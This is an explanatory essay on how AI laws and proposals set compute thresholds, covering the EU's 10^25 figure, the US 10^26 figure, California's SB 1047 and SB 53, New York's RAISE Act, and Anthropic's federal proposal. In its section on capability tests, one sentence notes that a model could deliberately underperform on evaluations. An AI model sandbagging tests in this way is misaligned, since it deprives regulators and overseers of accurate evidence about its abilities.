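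The EU AI Act could still cover a model like R1. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that training a student model below 10^25 may not be enough to avoid the Act, because regulators can also find high-impact capabilities through benchmarks and other technical tools. But the Commission would first have to notice the model and test it, and a numerical threshold was supposed to make that work easier.

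### What a law could measure instead

A law could apply to developers above a certain size, judged by revenue or by spending on AI. Annual spending includes the experiments, reinforcement learning and data generation that the compute count for a single model can miss. A size threshold would also avoid disputes over when one model ends and another begins. But by DeepSeek's own account, the final training run for V3 cost under $6 million, and a small company could distil a dangerous model for much less. A large company would also face duties even if all its models were harmless.

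Capability tests come closer than training compute to measuring what regulators care about, and Hooker wants an index of several measures, including tests for specific dangers such as help with biological weapons. But Heim and Koessler note that testers can't easily prove a model lacks an ability, because a slightly different prompt may bring it out. They add that a developer could choose favourable tests and a model could deliberately underperform. Tests also come too late if protection against theft must be in place from the start of training.

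The number of users indicates how many people a failure could affect, but a new model has no users yet. A stolen model, or one that its developer uses only internally, may never have many. Heim and Koessler see more promise in combining user numbers with compute, so that regulators catch widely used models as well as the largest ones.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November 2026 that companies adopt shared limits based on pretraining loss and other measures. Kaplan welcomed the data but thought loss had serious drawbacks as a limit. It doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, and it depends on how a company sets up its training and its test. A cap on loss could also lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the trends but not the values.

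Hooker mainly proposes a moving threshold that selects the top 5% to 10% of each year's models on an index of risk. Governments already adjust some thresholds automatically. The EU, for example, defines the risk of poverty as an income below 60% of the median. A percentage would always give regulators models to examine, but it would select the same share whether none of that year's models were dangerous or most were. The cut-off would also depend on which models people counted, since including thousands of tiny ones would lower it, and developers couldn't be sure before training whether their models would be selected.

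Heim and Koessler mention a simpler version, a threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. By Epoch AI's estimates, it would have been about 2 × 10^24 in October 2023, low enough to cover Falcon-180B, and would be about 5 × 10^25 now. The threshold would have risen about 25-fold in three years, while better algorithms were making models from small training runs more capable.

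### Were 10^26 and 10^25 the right places for the line?

Many critics accept that some compute threshold can be useful. Hooker would keep compute as one measure among several if regulators specified it properly. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* calls the order's approach a "plausible first draft" for making sure OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta discussed their plans with the government. It predicts that such thresholds will fail in rules that impose real costs on developers, partly because companies may learn to spread training across many sites.

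Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that a regulator should choose 10^25 if it had concluded that models like GPT-4 needed oversight, and 10^26 if it believed that no existing model had worrying abilities, even after later improvements. By that standard, 10^26 was a reasonable choice for the order in 2023, when *Frontier AI Regulation* expressed much the same belief. But it made little allowance for better techniques, and three years later it is hard to defend as the only trigger.

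Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models and had left an incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than most developers, so he expects the lower threshold to affect it more, which makes the recommendation more credible. According to EconoTimes, Sacks objected that 10^25 would burden smaller developers and help richer laboratories.

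The EU's 10^25 threshold did what the Commission said it wanted in 2023, but it will cover a growing number of models behind the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above the threshold by the end of 2028. The threshold also missed DeepSeek's V3 and R1, so it can be too low for some purposes and too high for others.

The order's biological threshold of 10^23 is the hardest to defend. The model xTrimoPGLM soon exceeded it about sixfold, and Hooker saw no sign that the model was clearly riskier than earlier ones. A developer could also avoid the threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a compute threshold made sense for specialised biological models, because researchers had barely studied how these models' abilities grow with compute, and data quality seemed to matter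 more.

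## How later laws and bills reused or changed the numbers

Officials abandoned the order's biological threshold, 10^23, first. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed replacing the order's interim thresholds with a rule that kept the main threshold at 10^26 but omitted the biological one. The 2023 order's drafters could say they needed a provisional figure quickly. Later rule writers had more time and evidence, so any better reason for 10^26 or 10^25 should appear in their texts.

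### Commerce, the Treasury and export controls

The Commerce proposal would have required companies to report quarterly on any training run above 10^26 operations that they were conducting or planned to begin within six months. For computing clusters, the department kept the capacity limit of 10^20 operations per second but raised the minimum networking speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It had evidently reviewed each of the order's technical figures, so it seems to have kept 10^26 deliberately, but it offered no new argument for the figure. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, which suggests that officials were still comfortable with a rule that might not yet apply to anyone.

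A month later, the Treasury chose a lower threshold for its rule on investment in China, which took effect in January 2025. The rule bans Americans from investing in Chinese developers of AI models trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences. Investors must also notify the Treasury of investments in developers of models above 10^23. When the Treasury proposed the rule in mid-2024, it asked for comments on 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 as possible limits for the ban. The lower limit fits the rule's purpose, because US officials were not trying to spare Chinese start-ups. Chinese developers also had fewer advanced chips, so a ban at 10^26 would have stopped very few deals.

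Within about a year, one administration set the threshold for biological models at 10^23 in the order and 10^24 at the Treasury, and set no separate threshold at Commerce. The differences suggest that officials did not agree on where biological danger begins.

In January 2025 Commerce used 10^26 again, in an export rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also required a licence to export the parameters of models trained with 10^26 operations or more, unless the developer had published them. The licence requirement was much stricter than the order's reporting requirement. It resembled the licence for "proliferation" in the unsigned 2023 memo, although the memo had suggested counting parameters at that stage.

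The export rule's one new idea about the threshold was to exempt closed models less powerful than the strongest model whose parameters anyone could download, because restricting exports of a weaker model would achieve nothing. The threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved. That is a good reason to move an export-control threshold, but it doesn't explain why the threshold should start at 10^26.

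President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, and Commerce never finished its reporting rule. Republicans had attacked the whole order in their 2024 platform as a hindrance to innovation, and on 23 January Trump ordered agencies to review everything done under it. Neither the platform nor the 23 January order included an argument that 10^26 was too high or too low. The export rule was based on a separate statute and lasted a few months longer than the 2023 order. On 13 May, two days before most companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and wouldn't enforce it in the meantime.

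### SB 1047 and Wiener's reason

California's SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of very large models to test them for the ability to cause mass casualties or comparable damage, and to be able to shut them down. The bill went through several versions, and LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares two of its definitions of a "covered model" with the definitions in the executive order. (LawAI is a research institute that studies the law of AI.)

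An early version of the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also any model that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The second criterion was meant to keep the bill applicable as algorithms improved. If training becomes 2.8 times more efficient each year, the rate implied by Scharre's figures, a developer in 2026 could match that 2024 model with about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, and the bill would still have applied. But developers would have had to predict a model's performance before training it.

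The final version dropped that clause and added a cost requirement, so a model was covered only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. In 2024 the two tests were nearly equivalent, since Clark had put the cost of 10^26 operations at about $104 million. If chips deliver 1.3 times as much computing per dollar each year, as Epoch AI estimates, 10^26 operations will cost about $47 million in 2027, and $100 million will buy about 2.1 × 10^26. The minimum size of a covered training run would therefore have risen each year under the final definition, whereas it would have fallen under the early one.

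The cost test was probably a concession to critics in the technology industry, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who said the bill would harm start-ups. ABC News reported that Ben Horowitz, one of the firm's founders, asked on a podcast what would happen if 10^26 turned out to be the size of model needed to cure cancer. Wiener defended the threshold in a letter to the firm in the summer of 2024, calling it "a clear way to exclude from safety testing requirements many models" that current evidence showed to be incapable of critical harm. He wrote that developers had already tested the models on the market for highly hazardous abilities, and that the bill wouldn't cover those models.

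This is a better argument than Alstott's remark that 10^26 was several times larger than any existing system, because Wiener appealed to test results rather than size. But the results only justify exempting the tested models. They don't show that danger begins at 10^26, and they would have supported a threshold of 7 × 10^25 nearly as well, because the largest tested models were probably trained with 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer.

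Wiener's argument also didn't hold for long. A safety test shows only what the tested model can do, and a model trained two years later with the same compute may be able to do more. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic training make biological weapons. Epoch AI estimated that the model took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train, but Nesov's revised estimate for the series is about 7.5 × 10^25. If Nesov is right, safety testing had not cleared a model below Wiener's threshold, though his argument depended on such models being found safe.

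Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he criticised the bill for using compute and cost to single out the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. Surprisingly, he signed SB 53 a year later, which also uses a 10^26 threshold.

### SB 53

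On 29 September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. It also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, but its duties are very different from SB 1047's. SB 53 requires developers to publish information about their safety practices and report serious incidents to the state, and it has no equivalent of SB 1047's shutdown requirement. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law's purpose as producing evidence about AI risks for future policy. A governor who distrusts a threshold can more easily accept it for this purpose, because a mistake would mean missing paperwork rather than a failure to test for risks involving weapons of mass destruction.

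SB 53 also changed what the threshold measures by counting compute from both the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other significant modification. The 2023 order had not specified whether this later compute counted. Because developers now use much more compute for reinforcement learning, the 10^26 threshold covers more models under SB 53 than it would if the state counted only pretraining.

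The bill replaced the $100 million test for models with a revenue test for companies. Any developer that trains a model above 10^26 has some duties, such as publishing a report when it releases the model. The heavier duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk, apply only if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. In its endorsement of the bill, Anthropic welcomed the exemptions for smaller companies, saying they were less likely to develop powerful models and should not face unnecessary burdens.

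A revenue test protects small companies more reliably than a compute threshold does. Before SB 53, a high compute threshold had to both identify potentially dangerous models and keep small developers out of the law. Because SB 53 uses revenue to protect small developers, lawmakers could have lowered the compute threshold without imposing the heaviest duties on start-ups, but they left it unchanged.

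SB 53's findings don't explain why the act uses 10^26. They acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. After the veto, Newsom had appointed a working group of experts, which considered how to choose the models a law should cover. LawAI told the group that compute was an excellent initial filter but worked best when paired with other tests, especially capability evaluations. SB 53 pairs a compute threshold with a test of company size but has no capability test.

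The law instead requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can verify the answer. It must also consider the thresholds that federal law and international standards use. This last requirement makes some sense, because companies can do one calculation for several governments if the thresholds match. It also makes a figure's use in one law an official reason to put it in another.

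*Trust but Verify* lists which companies SB 53 should cover among the choices California still has to make. Anthropic's December disclosure makes this question more pressing, because if most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations, including reinforcement learning, then most of a leading developer's recent models aren't frontier models under California law.

### New York and Illinois

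New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. This version copied both tests from SB 1047: more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. It also applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on training such models.

New York's bill took its main figure from California but added one original provision. A model distilled from a frontier model would also count as a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. The bill's sponsors introduced it in March 2025, two months after DeepSeek's R1 had made distillation a political subject. DeepSeek had reported spending a little under $6 million on the final training run for V3, just above New York's limit, though that may be a coincidence. Either way, the provision responds to a known way around compute thresholds. It wouldn't have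 covered DeepSeek's small distilled models, which cost far less than $5 million to train.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that replaced its test of developers' computing costs with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue. She justified following California by saying that the law would create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government lagged behind. A shared standard spares companies from checking several definitions. That gives New York a reason to match California's figure, whatever it is, but it isn't evidence about the risks of a model trained with 10^26 operations.

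Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. According to *Trust but Verify*, SB 53 inspired both the New York and the Illinois frameworks. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, groups the three states' laws together as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. It considers compulsory transparency the right place to begin, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* adds bills in Michigan and Massachusetts to the list and sees an emerging consensus on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks. That consensus is about what developers should have to do. Most of these states started from the same Californian text, so their agreement should not be read as several independent judgements that 10^26 is the right threshold.

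The table sets out the main American measures after the 2023 order.

| Measure | Compute test | Money test | Consequence | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final version (August 2024) | More than 10^26 | Computing costs above $100 million | Safety tests and shutdown ability | Vetoed |
| Commerce reporting rule (September 2024) | More than 10^26 | None | Quarterly reports | Never finished |
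| Treasury investment rule (October 2024) | More than 10^25; 10^24 for biology | None | Ban on US investment in Chinese developers | In force since January 2025 |
| Commerce export rule (January 2025) | 10^26 or more | None | Licence to export unpublished parameters | Abandoned in May 2025 |
| RAISE Act, as passed (June 2025) | More than 10^26 | Computing costs above $100 million | Safety plans and incident reports | Amended |
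| SB 53 (September 2025) | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Published safety framework and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework and incident reports | Takes effect in January 2027 |

### The EU keeps 10^25

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 left the systemic-risk threshold at 10^25. Guidelines can only interpret a law, so changing the figure would have required a delegated act. The Commission did, however, choose another compute threshold in the guidelines and gave a reason for it.

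The AI Act gives some duties to every general-purpose model but doesn't say how large a model must be to count as one. In a draft of April 2025, the Commission proposed 10^22 operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose. The final guidelines raised the figure to 10^23 and added that the model must be able to generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission explained that 10^23 is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data, a size that one of the Act's recitals already mentions. The standard formula bears this out if "large" means about as much data as Meta used for Llama 3:

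6 × (1 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^22

This figure therefore comes from the Act's own text, by a calculation that anyone can repeat. Nobody has published a comparable calculation for 10^25. The explanation for this figure is still incomplete, because the draft's 10^22 corresponds to the same billion parameters trained on about 1.7 trillion tokens, close to the amount Meta used for Llama 2. The Commission could have defended either figure, depending on how much training data it considered "large". But it did publish a draft, change the number, and then publish a reason.

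The guidelines also contain a fallback for companies that modify somebody else's model. If the company can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, it may instead compare the compute used for its modification with a third of the relevant legal threshold. For the systemic-risk class, that is about 3.3 × 10^24. SB 1047 had used a similar proportion, with a limit of 3 × 10^25 for modified models and 10^26 for new ones.

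DeepSeek's success in January 2025 strengthened the case for changing the 10^25 threshold, but it could support either lowering or raising it. V3 and R1 fell below the threshold, which is a reason to lower it. People who want to raise it can reply that if a model with V3's abilities can be trained with a third of that compute, the many models just above the threshold are no longer the most advanced ones, which the Act was meant to cover. Raising it to 10^26 would match the American states and release Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, from the systemic-risk duties.

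European companies mostly asked for delay instead. In July 2025 more than 40 of them, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause before the Act's main obligations took effect. The Commission refused to postpone the rules for general-purpose models, which took effect on schedule in August. In November 2025 it proposed amendments that would postpone the rules on high-risk uses but leave the 10^25 presumption unchanged.

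The Commission's review of the threshold is still open in late 2026. Even if it adopted a new figure in December, Parliament and the Council would normally have three months to object, so a change would be unlikely to take effect before the spring of 2027. A developer now planning a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations has to assume that the current threshold will apply.

The Commission's hesitation is understandable. Raising the threshold would free companies from duties they have already begun to meet, at a time when smaller models are becoming more capable. Lowering it would add developers to a group that is already larger than the Commission expected, and is less urgent because the Commission can designate individual models.

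### Washington turns to capability

The Trump administration's June 2026 order on voluntary testing selects models by their capabilities and does not bring back a compute trigger. The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a government can apply it before a model exists. That matters much less here, because the government wants to test finished models shortly before their release. Compute might still help officials decide which companies to approach, since they can't judge the capabilities of a model they haven't heard of.

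A capability standard gives officials more discretion than a compute threshold does. A company can calculate whether it has exceeded 10^26 operations, but not whether officials will find its model alarming. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, notes that the government can already block a model in practice, as it did with Anthropic's Fable 5, and argues that a formal mechanism open to quick challenge would be much better than such ad hoc intervention.

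Members of Congress and AI companies have meanwhile been drafting more permanent federal rules. According to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft in June 2026. They introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. OpenAI published its own federal blueprint in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the blueprint describes how federal law would override state laws in far more detail than it defines its thresholds. Any company that wants a federal law to replace SB 53 has an interest in settling that replacement first. The definitions matter at least as much to the public, because they determine which models the new law would cover once the state laws were gone.

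### Anthropic's proposal for 10^25

Eight days after OpenAI published its proposal, Anthropic published one that does include a compute threshold. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) recommends that federal obligations apply to developers of models that take more than 10^25 operations to train, if those developers also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

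The duties would be much heavier than those in the 2023 order. Developers would test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. They would publish a risk report every six months, engage an independent evaluator, maintain strong security and report serious incidents within 15 days. The government would also be able to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, though Anthropic offers several options for this and doesn't commit to one.

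Anthropic says its criteria reflect its "current understanding of training requirements for potentially dangerous models", a justification based on danger that nobody had given for 10^26 in 2023. It adds that these requirements may fall over time, so a threshold based on capabilities may become necessary. It wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year.

The framework doesn't identify the dangerous abilities that appear around 10^25 or include Anthropic's evidence for them. Some of the evidence came six months later, in Sam McCandlish's disclosure about the Claude models. According to 凤凰网, he explained that much of the recent progress had come from better algorithms, and that Anthropic had described 10^26 only as a starting point when it supported SB 53. He also wanted regulators to consider what models can do and how quickly AI is speeding up research, as well as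 the size of a single training run. His disclosure shows that 10^26 is too high to cover all the leading models. It doesn't settle whether 10^25 is low enough, and there is reason to doubt it, because DeepSeek's V3 was trained with only about a third of that compute.

The company test in Anthropic's proposal protects small companies, so the compute figure doesn't have to, and Anthropic can set it according to risk. Renting enough chips for 10^25 operations now costs about $5 million, if Clark's 2024 price has fallen at the rate Epoch AI estimates. Thousands of firms could afford to exceed that compute limit, but very few earn $500 million from AI. The company test therefore largely answers an apparent objection to the proposal, which is that it attaches heavier duties to a lower number, while Heim and Koessler hold that stricter duties call for higher thresholds.

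### The leaked draft and the quarrel over start-ups

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said it put the June framework into legislative language, in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces. David Sacks attacked the draft on 17 October under the heading "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but predicted that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes reports that on 30 November he again discussed the costs for smaller developers.

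Sacks is right that the compute line alone would cover many start-ups. His objection is much weaker against Anthropic's proposal as published in June, because a start-up would also have to meet a revenue or spending test. A company with $500 million in annual AI revenue isn't small by ordinary standards. His best defence is that he said "eventually". Anthropic would adjust the $500 million only for inflation, and AI revenues are growing far faster than prices, so more companies would meet the test every year. The annual review could correct this if the final bill includes one with the power to change the figures.

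Safety advocates criticized the same draft as too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could stop a dangerous model. The department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A federal threshold of 10^25 would then replace the state threshold of 10^26 and cover more models from the largest companies. But a developer with revenue below $500 million and a model above 10^26 could have fewer duties than it has now, because SB 53 imposes some duties on every developer above its compute threshold.

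Anthropic's draft departed from California's compute figure but, according to Cimino, took its definition of catastrophic risk directly from the state's law. SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Critics thought this too high for a national standard. Mowshowitz replied that such thresholds had always been a compromise between people worried about AI, who wanted them lower, and an industry that wanted them higher, and that recent incidents had shifted the balance between them.

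Anthropic agreed to revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Cimino answered four main criticisms, none of them about the 10^25 threshold. They concerned overriding state laws, the power to block models, the definition of catastrophic risk and how the law would be updated.
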